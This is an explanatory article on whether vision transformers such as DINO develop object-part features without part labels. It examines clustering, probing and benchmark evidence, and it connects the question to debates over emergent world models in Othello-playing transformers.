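# Object parts in vision transformers as an emergent world representation

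## What the claim says and what would test it

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Some vision transformers compute internal features that group by object part. The features at a cat's ear resemble those at a tiger's ear, although nobody labeled ears in the training images. One short sentence connects this finding to a debate over whether language models only pick up surface correlations or come to represent the things their data describe.

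The sentence comes from *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023), a study of small networks that play the board game Othello. The introduction defines a world model as the "encoding of semantic information about the true causal process" in a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. It gives two examples, the location and type of the pieces in a language model trained on chess and "object part classification in a visual transformer", citing a 2021 paper by Shir Amir and three colleagues for the second. The rest of the study is about Othello and does not mention the vision model again.

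"Classification" is a loose word for what the cited paper did. The paper, by Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues (2022), later appeared at a workshop as *On the Effectiveness of ViT Features as Local Semantic Descriptors*. They took networks that others had trained, extracted a vector for every patch and clustered the vectors. Many clusters covered what a person would call an ear or a tyre. They trained no part classifier, and the networks have no output that names a part, so names such as "ear" came from people looking at the clusters.

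*Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, an undated project report by the same three Othello researchers, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang, is apparently an earlier draft. It contains nearly the same sentence but wrongly describes the vision model as "trained for segmentation", meaning trained to outline the things in an image. The part clusters come from DINO, a ViT that Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained on photographs without labels. Amir and colleagues compared it with a second ViT, which had learned to classify whole images. Neither network was trained on outlines. The published paper rightly drops the phrase, because finding ears represented inside a network would be no surprise if people had taught it to outline ears.

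The chess example rests on behavioural evidence. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) gave their model the moves of a game so far, then the square of a piece about to move, and checked whether the square it predicted next was a legal destination. To test directly where the model placed the knights, for example, they had to add piece names to some of the moves in training. As Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Emergent World Representations*, the chess study did not examine the form of any internal representation. Later work did look inside chess models, and *Chess-World-Model* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Karvonen on board state and player skill. But the sentence as written relies on legal moves for chess and on clusters for vision, and neither quite matches the sentence's own definition.

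### One image inside a vision transformer

Take a colour photograph of a dog facing the camera, only 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Grass fills the left edge and a brown fence post fills the right. In the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced, an image of height H and width W cut into patches P pixels wide gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. With 8-pixel patches the dog picture yields 16 of them, in a grid of four by four. Number them row by row. The ears fall in patches 2 and 3, the eyes in 6 and 7, the muzzle in 10 and 11 and the chest in 14 and 15. The post takes up patches 4, 8, 12 and 16.

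Each patch holds 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 colour values. A learned linear map turns these into a vector of fixed length. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs for each place in the grid, to produce a patch token. So the token for patch 2 starts out with information about the pixels of one ear and their place in the picture. Before training, the position embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, neighbouring patches have similar position embeddings, and the pattern of similarities shows the grid's rows and columns.

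The network also adds one token, [CLS] (short for "class"), that doesn't belong to any patch. It gathers information from the whole sequence, and its final state represents the entire image.

All 17 tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a step called self-attention, in which tokens exchange information, followed by a small network that works on every token separately. For self-attention the layer computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token, compared with the keys of all the tokens, determines how much it draws on each of them. For tokens *i* and *j* the weight is

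$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D_h})}$$

where $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights for each token add up to 1, and token *i* receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Suppose the token at patch 2 has weight 0.6 on the other ear, 0.3 on itself and 0.1 spread over everything else. What it receives is then mostly the value vector of the other ear. A layer runs several of these operations side by side (they are known as heads), combines their results and adds them to the token.

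The vector at patch 2 occupies the ear's place in the sequence, but by the last layer it may hold information from anywhere in the picture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers.

Real models are somewhat larger. The small DINO network with 8-pixel patches splits a 224-by-224-pixel image into 784 patches and uses 785 tokens. It has 12 layers, and each token is a list of 384 numbers. Amir and colleagues mostly used the keys as their part descriptors because keys did somewhat better in their tests than queries, values or tokens.

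### What "without supervision" can mean

In supervised training, the photograph comes with the label "dog". A classifier attached to the final [CLS] token predicts a label, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. The label doesn't mark where the ears are, so even a supervised ViT learns without *part* labels, and any part features in it would be a by-product.

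DINO's training is self-supervised, meaning it uses no labels and makes its task from the images themselves. The network has to give matching outputs for different views of the same image. It still has a [CLS] token, but no label is attached to it.

DINO is far from unsupervised in the remaining, stricter sense, in which people would have no say in what the network sees. Its training images come from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs sorted into a thousand classes. Caron and colleagues discarded the labels but still used the images people had selected. They also chose how to make the views. Large crops cover, for example, more than half of the image and small ones less than half, and the views are also altered by random colour changes, blurring and solarization (which inverts the brighter pixels). A small crop of the dog picture might contain little besides an ear. Training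 the network to match that crop to a view of the whole dog rewards it for treating ear and dog as belonging together, and the colour changes discourage it from relying on colour. These choices are sensible, but people made them, and they steer the network towards objects, so "without supervision" in this claim can only mean without labels.

*Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) suggests why part features might arise without labels that call for them in a related kind of training, where the network has to reconstruct hidden patches. It argues that knowing how an object is put together helps in guessing the missing piece.

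### Reading activations with a probe

Clustering shows which vectors are alike. To find out whether a particular fact can be read from the vectors, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a trained network's activations as input. For object parts, they would start with a few thousand photographs in which people have labeled the parts. They would run the photographs through the network, keeping its weights frozen, and store the vector at each patch with the label for that patch. They would then train the probe on most of these pairs and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes one weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each part and picks the part with the highest score.

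The trouble is that the probe learns too. An accurate probe may owe its success to its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, objected to an older comparison of probes with thermometers. They preferred to think of craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as on materials. Their remedy is a control task, which gives the inputs random labels that only the probe itself could learn. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

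$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

Suppose a probe names parts correctly 90% of the time but also gets 85% on random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is only five points. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that with a gap that small, nobody can tell whether the probe found the intended property or exploited something spurious.

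Simple probes are usually the safer choice. In part-of-speech labelling, Hewitt and Liang got higher selectivity from linear probes than from small neural networks of similar accuracy. Chiu and colleagues worried that a two-layer probe used on Othello was expressive enough to "hallucinate" a world. Another check is to run the same probe on an untrained network. In the original Othello experiments, Li and colleagues found that two-layer probes misread about 26% of the squares from a network with random weights, compared with less than 2% at the best layer of a trained one.

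### Four questions for the evidence

"World model" is a slippery term. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) complains that it has no precise definition. The most usable attempt for this purpose is by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, all three of whom worked on the original Othello study. They start from a world *w*, here a real dog on real grass. An observation function α, here the camera, turns it into input, and the first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the input into activations. The activations contain a world model if some simple function *g* of them agrees with a simple description φ of the world itself:

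$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

For the dog picture, φ could be a person who names the part in each of the 16 patches, and *g* could be a linear probe. The definition covers only the state of the world, whereas a "world model" in reinforcement learning usually also has to predict the effects of actions. No one claims that a ViT with ear features can predict what happens when the dog turns its head.

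Trivial cases can satisfy the equation alone, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions. They call a world model emergent only if no equally simple function could recover it from the network's *output*. The "trained for segmentation" mistake would matter here, because a network that outputs part outlines fails this condition. DINO outputs a description of a whole view, and a supervised ViT outputs a list of class scores. Neither output is a map of parts, so this condition is not among the open questions.

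One test of the claim is whether part identity is present in the activations. Chiu and colleagues count a representation as "formed" if a linear map can extract it, and the same standard should apply to object parts. But the extracted labels are harder to check for parts than for Othello, where a short program computes the true state of every square, because someone has to decide where a dog's muzzle ends and its forehead begins. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* avoids this problem by using grids of synthetic objects, so it does not test the claim on photographs.

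Even if the parts can be read out, the vectors may encode only position, colour and texture. The fence post in patch 4 is brown and in the top row, just like the ears. A vector that recorded only "brown, near the top" would group all three patches together, and over a thousand portraits of brown dogs it would look like quite a good ear detector. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could get it from the raw input. That condition is too lenient for images. The texture of fur is not a linear function of pixel values, so a detector of fur alone could outperform a linear probe on the pixels without encoding anything about ears. A more convincing test keeps the part and changes its position, colour or texture, for example by using a dog on its back or a cartoon dog with blue ears.

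Another question is whether the network represents which parts belong to the same object. In a picture of two dogs, a network could correctly mark all four ears as ears without representing which two belong to the same dog. Two animals stood in front of the camera, so a representation of the "true causal process" that leaves this out is missing something fairly basic. The 2025 definition has no separate condition for this grouping, because it lets the description of the world leave out as much detail as one likes. Othello barely raises the problem, since every disc sits on a fixed square of a single board.

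The final question is whether the model uses the information, since a probe can succeed on something that the later layers ignore. Chiu and colleagues call a representation "utilized" if editing it changes the output in a predictable way. Hazineh and colleagues read the board from the last two layers of an eight-layer network with 99.5% accuracy, yet editing those layers had almost no effect on the predicted moves. A one-layer network also encoded the board and played legal moves about 95% of the time, apparently without using that encoding.

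The experiment is harder to set up in vision. When an experimenter flips a disc in Othello-GPT, the rules of the game determine which moves should become legal. No such rule exists for changing "ear" to "muzzle" at patch 2 of a DINO network, because the output is a vector with no assigned meaning. The 2025 definition still makes a test possible, since it counts a world model as causal if the model predicts even one simplified aspect of the output. For DINO, someone first has to choose that aspect, for instance by training a classifier on top of the network, and the result of the edit then depends partly on that choice.

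## Grouping image patches without part labels

In 2021 Caron and colleagues observed that DINO's attention maps roughly outline the objects in a photograph. They plotted the weight that the [CLS] token in the last layer gives to each patch, which is the [CLS] row of the attention matrix *A*. A 480×480-pixel image cut into 8×8-pixel patches gives 3,600 weights. These are high on the main objects and low on most of the background. The small DINO network has six heads, so it produces six maps per image, and different heads highlight different objects or parts. In the published examples, some heads highlight a small flag and a partly hidden clump of bushes.

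To measure how good the outlines were, they kept the most heavily weighted patches, up to 60% of the total weight, and treated them as a mask *M*. They compared it with an outline *G* drawn by people. The Jaccard index divides the area the two share by the area that either of them covers:

$$J = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M \cup G|}$$

DINO with 16-pixel patches scored 45.9 out of 100 on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard collection with hand-drawn outlines. A ViT of the same size trained with labels scored 27.3, and one with random weights scored 22.0. A score of 45.9 indicates a rough outline, though DINO was not trained to produce outlines.

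The gap between the two trained networks depends partly on which tokens and layers are compared. Caron and colleagues also tested the patch tokens, by carrying an object's outline from one video frame to the next through the most similar patches. DINO scored 69.9 and a supervised ViT 66.0, so the supervised network had apparently kept most of the layout too, though the attention of its [CLS] token didn't show it. *Teaching Matters* (2022) ran the 60% test at every layer and found the supervised network far behind only in the later ones. Three other self-supervised methods (MoCo, MAE and BEiT) produced maps that fit the objects about as well as DINO's.

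A mask of this kind separates a dog from the lawn but not the dog's ear from its muzzle. To separate the parts, Amir and colleagues used the vectors at the individual patches.

### From patches to parts

Their method adds no training. It starts with the small DINO network and 8-pixel patches, but moves the patch window only 4 pixels at a time, so that neighbouring patches overlap. With image height *H*, patch size *P* and step *s*, each column of the grid has

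$$\frac{H - P}{s} + 1$$

patches. A 224-pixel image then yields 55 × 55 = 3,025 vectors, nearly four times as many as the ordinary grid. DINO had never seen overlapping patches in training, so Amir and colleagues interpolated the position embeddings to fit. At each patch they took the last layer's keys from all six heads and joined them into a single vector.

Next they pooled the vectors from every patch of every image and ran k-means on them. K-means starts with provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. An automatic rule chose the number of clusters in this first round.

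Some of the clusters cover grass or sky, and Amir and colleagues used DINO's own attention to discard them. Let $S_k^I$ be the patches of image *I* that fall in cluster *k*. The saliency of this segment is the average [CLS] attention it receives:

$$\mathrm{Sal}(S_k^I) = \frac{1}{|S_k^I|}\sum_{i \in S_k^I} \mathrm{Attn}_i^I$$

Each image in which the saliency reaches a threshold τ counts as one vote for the cluster:

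$$\mathrm{Votes}(k) = \sum_I \mathbf{1}\left[\,\mathrm{Sal}(S_k^I) \ge \tau\,\right]$$

The printed formula in *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* has the sum inside the condition, but the accompanying text describes a count like this one. A cluster is foreground if more than a set share of the images vote for it. The paper's supplement gives the threshold as 0.065 and the share as 75%.

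They then ran k-means again on the foreground vectors alone, this time with a fixed number of clusters, and took these clusters as the parts. A conditional random field (CRF) smooths the labels by encouraging neighbouring pixels of similar colour to take the same one. The crisp edges in the published pictures therefore come partly from the pixel colours and partly from the ViT.

This example uses four patches from the dog picture in the previous section and four from a picture of a cat on a sofa. To keep it simple, each patch's vector has only two numbers.

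| Patch | Vector | [CLS] attention | First clustering | Second clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's ear | (8, 6) | 0.10 | A | part 1 |
| Dog's muzzle | (8, 2) | 0.14 | A | part 2 |
| Grass | (1, 4) | 0.01 | B | removed |
| Fence post | (0, 5) | 0.03 | B | removed |
| Cat's ear | (7, 7) | 0.12 | A | part 1 |
| Cat's muzzle | (9, 1) | 0.08 | A | part 2 |
| Sofa | (1, 3) | 0.02 | B | removed |
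| Wall | (2, 4) | 0.02 | B | removed |

With two clusters, the first round separates the animals (A, centred on (8, 4)) from everything else (B, centred on (1, 4)). Cluster A has a saliency of 0.12 in the dog picture and 0.10 in the cat picture, so it gets a vote from each image. Cluster B has a saliency of 0.02 in both and gets no votes. The second round groups the two ears together because the dog's ear is 1.4 units from the cat's ear but 4 units from the dog's muzzle.

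The grouping depends entirely on those distances. If the vectors mainly encoded species, the same procedure would return a "dog" part and a "cat" part, with no sign of an error. If the user asked for three parts, the procedure would have to split either the ears or the muzzles. If the fence post's vector had been close to those of the ears, the post would have joined cluster A, and the vote would not have removed it, because the vote removes only whole clusters.

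The clusters often look right on real photographs. The method recovered tyres, spokes, frame and saddle from a pair of images showing a bicycle and a unicycle. On about 1,500 animal faces, with ten parts requested, it gave ears one label across species, foreheads another and whiskers a third. Some of the pairs included cartoon characters such as Pikachu, and fur texture can't explain a match with a drawing. But the pairs are a few pictures that the researchers collected from the web. To get stable clusters from two images, they added flipped and randomly cropped copies, and a third round of clustering for cluttered scenes. They describe the method as sensitive to its parameters in this setting.

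### What the vectors record at different layers

Amir and colleagues also examined the vectors without clustering them, for example with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They ran 18 animal pictures through the network, applied PCA to the keys at several depths and turned the leading components into colours. In the early layers the colours mostly reflect a patch's position in the image, in the deep layers they separate a dog from its background, and in the middle layers they do some of both. Position still has some effect in the layer used for parts, but less than in the early layers, which partly answers the concern that an "ear" vector only records "near the top".

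A stronger test used t-SNE, which plots long vectors as points on a flat map and tries to keep near neighbours close together. The researchers extracted the last layer's keys from ten images in each of five animal categories, then coloured each point by the body part that human annotators had marked there and used its shape to show the species. DINO's points grouped mainly by body part, across species, while the supervised ViT's points grouped by species, regardless of part. Because the part labels existed beforehand, the researchers could not have chosen them to fit the groups.

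The contrast is real, but it looks larger in the picture than it is. The two maps were made with different settings, which can noticeably change a t-SNE picture. DINO used 8-pixel patches, while the supervised network used 16-pixel patches. The t-SNE parameter that sets roughly how many neighbours are considered for each point was 300 for DINO and 500 for the supervised network, whose map also had a further adjustment.

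Testing the last layer also understates how well a classifier separates parts, because that layer is used to predict the category. In *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors*, Amir and colleagues report that the supervised ViT separated parts better two layers earlier. They also used the discovered parts to predict the positions of facial landmarks in the CelebA celebrity photographs. With four parts, the error was 11.36 for DINO and 12.83 for the supervised network, and both beat several methods built for the purpose. Faces all belong to one category, so grouping by category doesn't interfere with finding parts there. The supervised network seems to hold a good deal of part information that differences between species obscure in its last layer.

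### Scores on birds

The main numerical test uses CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species in which people labelled up to 15 points on each bird, such as the beak and throat. Methods were once usually scored by their error in predicting those points from the centres of the parts they discovered. *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction* (Choudhury, Laina and colleagues, 2021) showed that this score measures little. A model given only the true position of the throat would have beaten the earlier unsupervised part-segmentation methods. It would also have beaten the later results of Amir and colleagues on two of the three CUB subsets.

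Choudhury and colleagues proposed two scores for groupings instead. Normalized mutual information (NMI) asks how much a patch's cluster tells you about its true part. In a common form,

$$\mathrm{NMI}(C, P) = \frac{2\,I(C;P)}{H(C) + H(P)}$$

where *C* is the cluster, *P* the annotated part, *I* the information they share and *H* the uncertainty in each. It is 0 if the clusters are uninformative and 100 (as a percentage) if they match the parts exactly under some renaming. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) goes through pairs of points and checks whether those that share a part also share a cluster, with a correction that puts random grouping at about 0. Neither score needs the clusters to have names, or to be as many as the annotated parts. Versions marked FG, for foreground, leave out the background, which is the easy part of the job.

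Two older methods serve as comparisons. DFF factorizes the activations of a convolutional network, the kind of image network that came before ViTs. SCOPS trains a network to divide objects into parts, with help from the objects' true outlines. All the methods below predict four parts.

| Method | Outlines given? | FG-NMI | FG-ARI | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFF | no | 32.4 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
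| SCOPS | yes | 39.1 | 17.9 | 24.4 | 7.1 |
| Amir and colleagues | no | 39.4 | 19.2 | 38.9 | 16.1 |
| Choudhury and colleagues | yes | 46.0 | 21.0 | 43.5 | 19.6 |

This is a strong result for a method with no training of its own. However, much of the improvement over DFF concerns the background, since the lead falls from 13 points in NMI to 7 when the background is excluded. Amir and colleagues list DFF as unsupervised, which is generous because its convolutional features came from a network trained on ImageNet labels. As a separate baseline, Choudhury and colleagues ran plain k-means on features from VGG19, another convolutional network trained on labels, and reached an FG-NMI of 34.9. Rough part groups could therefore be found before DINO, which made them cleaner and removed the need for labels.

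An FG-NMI of 39.4 is also far from the maximum of 100. Some of that gap is unavoidable because four clusters can't match 15 annotated points one to one, but the clusters still don't capture most of what the annotators marked.

Later papers report lower scores for the method. *PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) and *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) both list an NMI of 31.18 for four parts, compared with 38.9 in the original paper, and neither explains the difference. For CelebA, Xia and colleagues list an NMI of 1.38, which would mean that the clusters contain almost no information about which facial point is which. This is hard to reconcile with the low landmark error on the same dataset. The eyes, nose and mouth may all have been assigned to one cluster, or something may have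 gone wrong in the run. The exact scores for plain clustering are evidently unreliable.

### Where people enter

Researchers make several choices when they turn DINO's activations into a picture with each part coloured in. The most obvious is the number of parts. Choudhury and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition of a part. A person can be divided into four limbs, a torso and a head, or into parts as small as fingers. K-means returns as many groups as the user requests. Xia and colleagues found that when this number is large, clustering DINO's features marks small round patches as separate parts for no reason a person would recognize.

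The choice of vector is surprisingly important. Amir and colleagues compared the four candidates on forty sets of six photographs from related categories. The task was to outline the objects that the photographs in each set had in common.

| Vector | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Keys | 79.5 |
| Queries | 72.7 |
| Tokens | 69.2 |
| Values | 49.2 |

Thresholding DINO's attention maps, without any clustering, scored 75.0, higher than three of the four vectors. This test concerns whole objects. The only comparable numbers closer to parts come from matching points across images, where keys again did best. Keys have since become the usual choice, according to the survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024), because they locate things better than queries or values. The choice is reasonable, but although the original paper's title refers to "ViT features", its part results use one of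 several vectors from one layer of one family of networks.

Other settings are less visible. The researchers selected which attention heads to include in the vote, which raised the score in the same object test by about five points compared with using all six. For CelebA, they replaced the vote with their own rule, which kept compact clusters near the centre of the image. This works because CelebA faces are centred, which the researchers knew without the network. Finally, a person names the parts, for example by identifying the orange regions as ears. For the bird comparisons, the paper shows randomly chosen images, which are much more convincing than the hand-picked pairs.

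These choices can make part information look tidier and more dominant than it is, but they can't add it to vectors that lack it. *Betrayed by Attention* (2023), a study of objects in video, found that clustering DINO's features gave "very noisy clusters", while clustering its attention maps separated the objects. This is partly to be expected, since vectors that group all ears together are a poor guide to which animal an ear belongs to. But it also shows that how well clustering works depends heavily on its purpose.

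The patch grid is also a limit, because a patch on the border between ear and forehead contains pixels from both. In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, Rawlekar and Gupta (2026) examined more than 26,000 foreground patches and found that those on a border could be assigned to a single part less confidently. Their method, Part-DINO, still requires no training. It divides the image into regions along visible edges, averages the DINO features inside each region, and clusters the averages. It beat other training-free methods on four benchmarks, including CUB and CelebA. Because the gain comes from edges in the pixels, it is better evidence of how to read DINO's features than of what they contain.

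### Adding training to get better parts

DINO has two larger successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, and researchers now often build other methods on the patch features these networks produce. *Self-Supervised Learning of Object Parts for Semantic Segmentation* (2022), an early example, added a round of training in which the network learns to cluster patches, explicitly aiming to find object parts.

PDiscoFormer, the method of Aniraj and colleagues, starts from DINOv2 and a collection of photographs with class labels, such as the species of each bird. It arranges the patch tokens in a grid and learns *K* part prototypes, which are vectors of the same length as the tokens, plus one for the background. The share of patch (*i*, *j*) that goes to prototype *k* is

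$$a_{ij}^k = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z_{ij} - p^k\rVert^2 + \gamma_k)}{\sum_l \exp(-\lVert z_{ij} - p^l\rVert^2 + \gamma_l)}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the patch's token, $p^k$ the prototype and γ random noise. This resembles k-means with soft assignments, except that training decides where the centres go. The model has to name the species from the parts it finds. Further penalties make the parts differ from one another, move along when the image is shifted or rotated, form a few connected regions, and turn up somewhere in every batch of images. Another penalty pushes the background towards the edges of the frame.

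With four parts on CUB, PDiscoFormer reached an NMI of 58.13 when it also adjusted a few of DINOv2's own inputs, such as the position embeddings. It scored 52.88 with the ViT completely frozen and 34.32 with ResNet-101, a convolutional network, in place of the ViT. So the penalties need suitable features to produce good parts. The comparison doesn't isolate why the ViT's features worked better, because the two networks differ in design and training.

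Xia and colleagues train their model without class labels. It hides most of an image's patches, up to 90% in the best setting, and learns to reconstruct the image. It fills each hidden patch with one of a small set of learned part vectors, chosen by similarity to the features of a frozen ViT. A part vector helps only if it suits all the patches it fills, which pushes the model to group patches that look similar. Here too, extra penalties require several distinct parts to appear. With four parts, the method reached an NMI of 58.93 on CUB, slightly above PDiscoFormer.

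Their NMI includes the background, so a method can earn a high score by finding the object and ignoring its parts. In one control experiment, they removed the penalty that keeps parts distinct and tested the model on PartImageNet, a dataset with many kinds of object, with the number of parts set to eight. NMI rose from 33.5 to 55.7, even though the model now grouped dissimilar regions together and sometimes marked only the object as a whole.

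*Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (2026) trains models that sort DINOv3's features into a few vectors for objects and more for their parts. With the small DINOv3 network, one model correctly answered 48.3% of the questions in GQA, a test about images, using 28 part vectors, and 45.9% using 7 object vectors. The gain is weak evidence that the part vectors correspond to parts, because 28 vectors can carry more detail than 7 whatever they represent.

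These methods find parts better than plain clustering does, but they are weaker evidence that the parts were already in the features. As with an expressive probe, the training itself may produce the parts. PDiscoFormer's prototypes learn from thousands of labelled birds, and the species labels reward regions that distinguish one species from another. The penalties also specify much of what a part should be. When Aniraj and colleagues removed the penalty that makes parts follow an image's shifts and rotations, NMI with 16 parts fell from 73.4 to 56.9. A frozen ViT's score of 52.88 shows that its features are useful for building a part detector, but not that DINOv2 had already grouped its patches into those parts. The gain over clustered DINO features, which scored 31.18, combines the effects of the added training and a newer network.

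The frozen version's mistakes support the same conclusion. On PartImageNet, Aniraj and colleagues found that one of its parts covered the snout on dogs and leopards but the face on a bear and an alligator.

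## Classifying parts with labelled probes

Hazineh and colleagues' phrase "object part classification" describes a later study better than the one they cited. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning* (2023), Zhu, Qi and colleagues trained classifiers to name parts that people had already marked in photographs, using a network's activations. They suspected that self-supervised networks would do well because the random crops and partly hidden images used to train them usually show only part of an object.

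The comparison covered seven frozen ViTs of the same size (ViT-B, which has 12 layers). DeiT was trained to classify images using labels. MoCo v3 and DINO were trained to match different views of the same image. BEiT, MAE and CAE were trained with masked image modelling, in which the network predicts hidden patches from visible ones. iBOT was trained with both view matching and masking.

### Pictures of single parts

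The first experiments used the birds in CUB and the people in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Zhu and colleagues chose four of CUB's annotated points (right eye, right leg, left wing and tail) and three of COCO's (nose, right wrist and left ankle). They cut out a square around each point, as wide as the distance to the nearest other point, then enlarged it to 224 by 224 pixels and ran it through the network as a separate image. The chosen points are far apart, which makes the task easier, but the researchers report the same conclusion with all the points.

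One of their tests, retrieval, involves no training. Each crop serves once as the query, and the program ranks all the others by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. The score for a query is its average precision, usually

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k} \frac{m_k}{k}$$

where *R* is the number of other crops that show the same part, *k* runs over their places in the ranking, and $m_k$ counts how many of them appear in the first *k* places. A perfect ranking scores 100 (as a percentage). With four equally common parts, a random ranking scores about 25.

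The other two tests each train a probe. The linear probe predicts the part from the [CLS] token. The attentive probe adds an attention step with a trainable query, so training also determines which patches get the most weight.

| Encoder | Retrieval, CUB | Retrieval, COCO | Linear, CUB | Linear, COCO | Attentive, CUB | Attentive, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (labels) | 35.0 | 44.1 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
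| MoCo v3 | 50.8 | 52.3 | 93.8 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 95.3 |
| DINO | 48.9 | 51.8 | 93.2 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.5 |
| BEiT | 27.9 | 35.3 | 55.4 | 69.3 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| MAE | 28.5 | 37.1 | 86.9 | 88.0 | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| CAE | 58.0 | 57.0 | 89.5 | 91.1 | 95.8 | 95.5 |
| iBOT | 49.3 | 59.2 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 95.8 | 95.1 |

iBOT is the best at retrieval on COCO, but CAE leads it by almost nine points on CUB. The claim in the study's text that iBOT is the best at retrieval therefore doesn't hold on both datasets.

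DINO's lead over DeiT on the birds is nearly 14 points in retrieval but only 2.3 with a linear probe. Retrieval compares whole vectors, so it is affected by differences unrelated to parts, which a probe can learn to ignore. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first for the species and the second for the part. A sparrow's eye is (9, 2), a sparrow's tail is (9, −2) and a gull's eye is (−9, 2). The sparrow's eye has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the sparrow's tail and −0.91 with the gull's eye, so retrieval ranks the tail above the other eye. A linear probe that uses only the second number classifies all three correctly.

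DeiT's vectors seem to be a milder case of this. When Zhu and colleagues ran retrieval on whole objects from COCO, DeiT scored 71.2 and DINO 38.0, although DINO had scored higher on parts. This fits the t-SNE maps of Amir and colleagues, in which the supervised network's points grouped by species. The linear probe shows that DeiT's vectors contain the part, even though the part has less influence on the distances between them. The gap is also narrow because the task is easy. With scores this close to 100%, a lead of 2.3 points means DINO's probe makes about a quarter fewer errors.

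In the extreme case, MAE, the retrieval score on the birds is barely better than random, yet a linear probe classifies the part correctly 86.9% of the time. Poor retrieval or messy clusters are therefore weak evidence that a network lacks part information.

All these scores measure how well a network recognizes a picture of a part. With the earlier dog photograph, the test would enlarge the ear until it fills the frame, and the network would have to classify the whole image. Amir and colleagues were interested in the vector at patch 2 while the rest of the dog surrounds it. A network could do well on enlarged parts and badly on parts in context, or the reverse. Zhu and colleagues chose enlarged crops because they leave the position embeddings as they were in training and keep information about other parts from reaching the vector through attention.

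They also argue that the networks had already been trained on such close-ups, since random cropping often enlarges a small piece of an image. DINO's smallest training crops covered 5% of an image and DeiT's 8%, which might favour DINO slightly. But MoCo v3 and CAE had the same lower limit as DeiT and beat DeiT in bird retrieval by 16 and 23 points, so training on close-ups can't be the main explanation.

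### Parts in their surroundings

The segmentation test in the same study is closer to the original claim. The network receives the full photograph, and a single linear layer assigns a class to each location from the patch tokens there. Zhu and colleagues used three datasets with hand-labelled parts: ADE20K-Part (209 part classes), Pascal-Part (193) and LIP (19), which covers only people. For the first two, they also trained the layer to label the whole objects the parts belong to, with 59 and 16 classes respectively. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the Jaccard index averaged over classes.

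| Encoder | ADE20K objects | ADE20K parts | Pascal objects | Pascal parts | LIP parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (labels) | 52.6 | 27.3 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 41.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 50.2 | 27.1 | 89.4 | 27.1 | 41.9 |
| DINO | 50.8 | 28.9 | 88.0 | 27.8 | 41.0 |
| BEiT | 28.6 | 18.6 | 56.4 | 14.8 | 27.2 |
| MAE | 41.0 | 26.3 | 76.1 | 24.3 | 38.2 |
| CAE | 47.4 | 28.4 | 83.3 | 27.8 | 43.7 |
| iBOT | 55.2 | 32.2 | 92.1 | 30.7 | 44.6 |

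DeiT, the supervised network, has an advantage on ADE20K's objects that largely disappears on its parts. It beats DINO by 1.8 points on objects but trails it by 1.6 on parts. MAE reaches 78% of DeiT's score on objects and 96% on parts.

It is less clear whether self-supervised networks are better than supervised ones at classifying parts. On LIP, DINO is slightly behind DeiT. The researchers say that CAE beats DeiT by "large margins" on all three datasets, but the margin on Pascal-Part is only 0.4 points. When they varied the learning rate on LIP, scores moved by up to 0.6 points even excluding the lowest rate, so gaps of half a point mean little. Only iBOT is well ahead of DeiT on every dataset, by three to five points.

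The part scores are low partly because there are so many classes. Pascal-Part has about 12 part classes for each kind of object, so a probe apparently has to identify the animal as well as the part.

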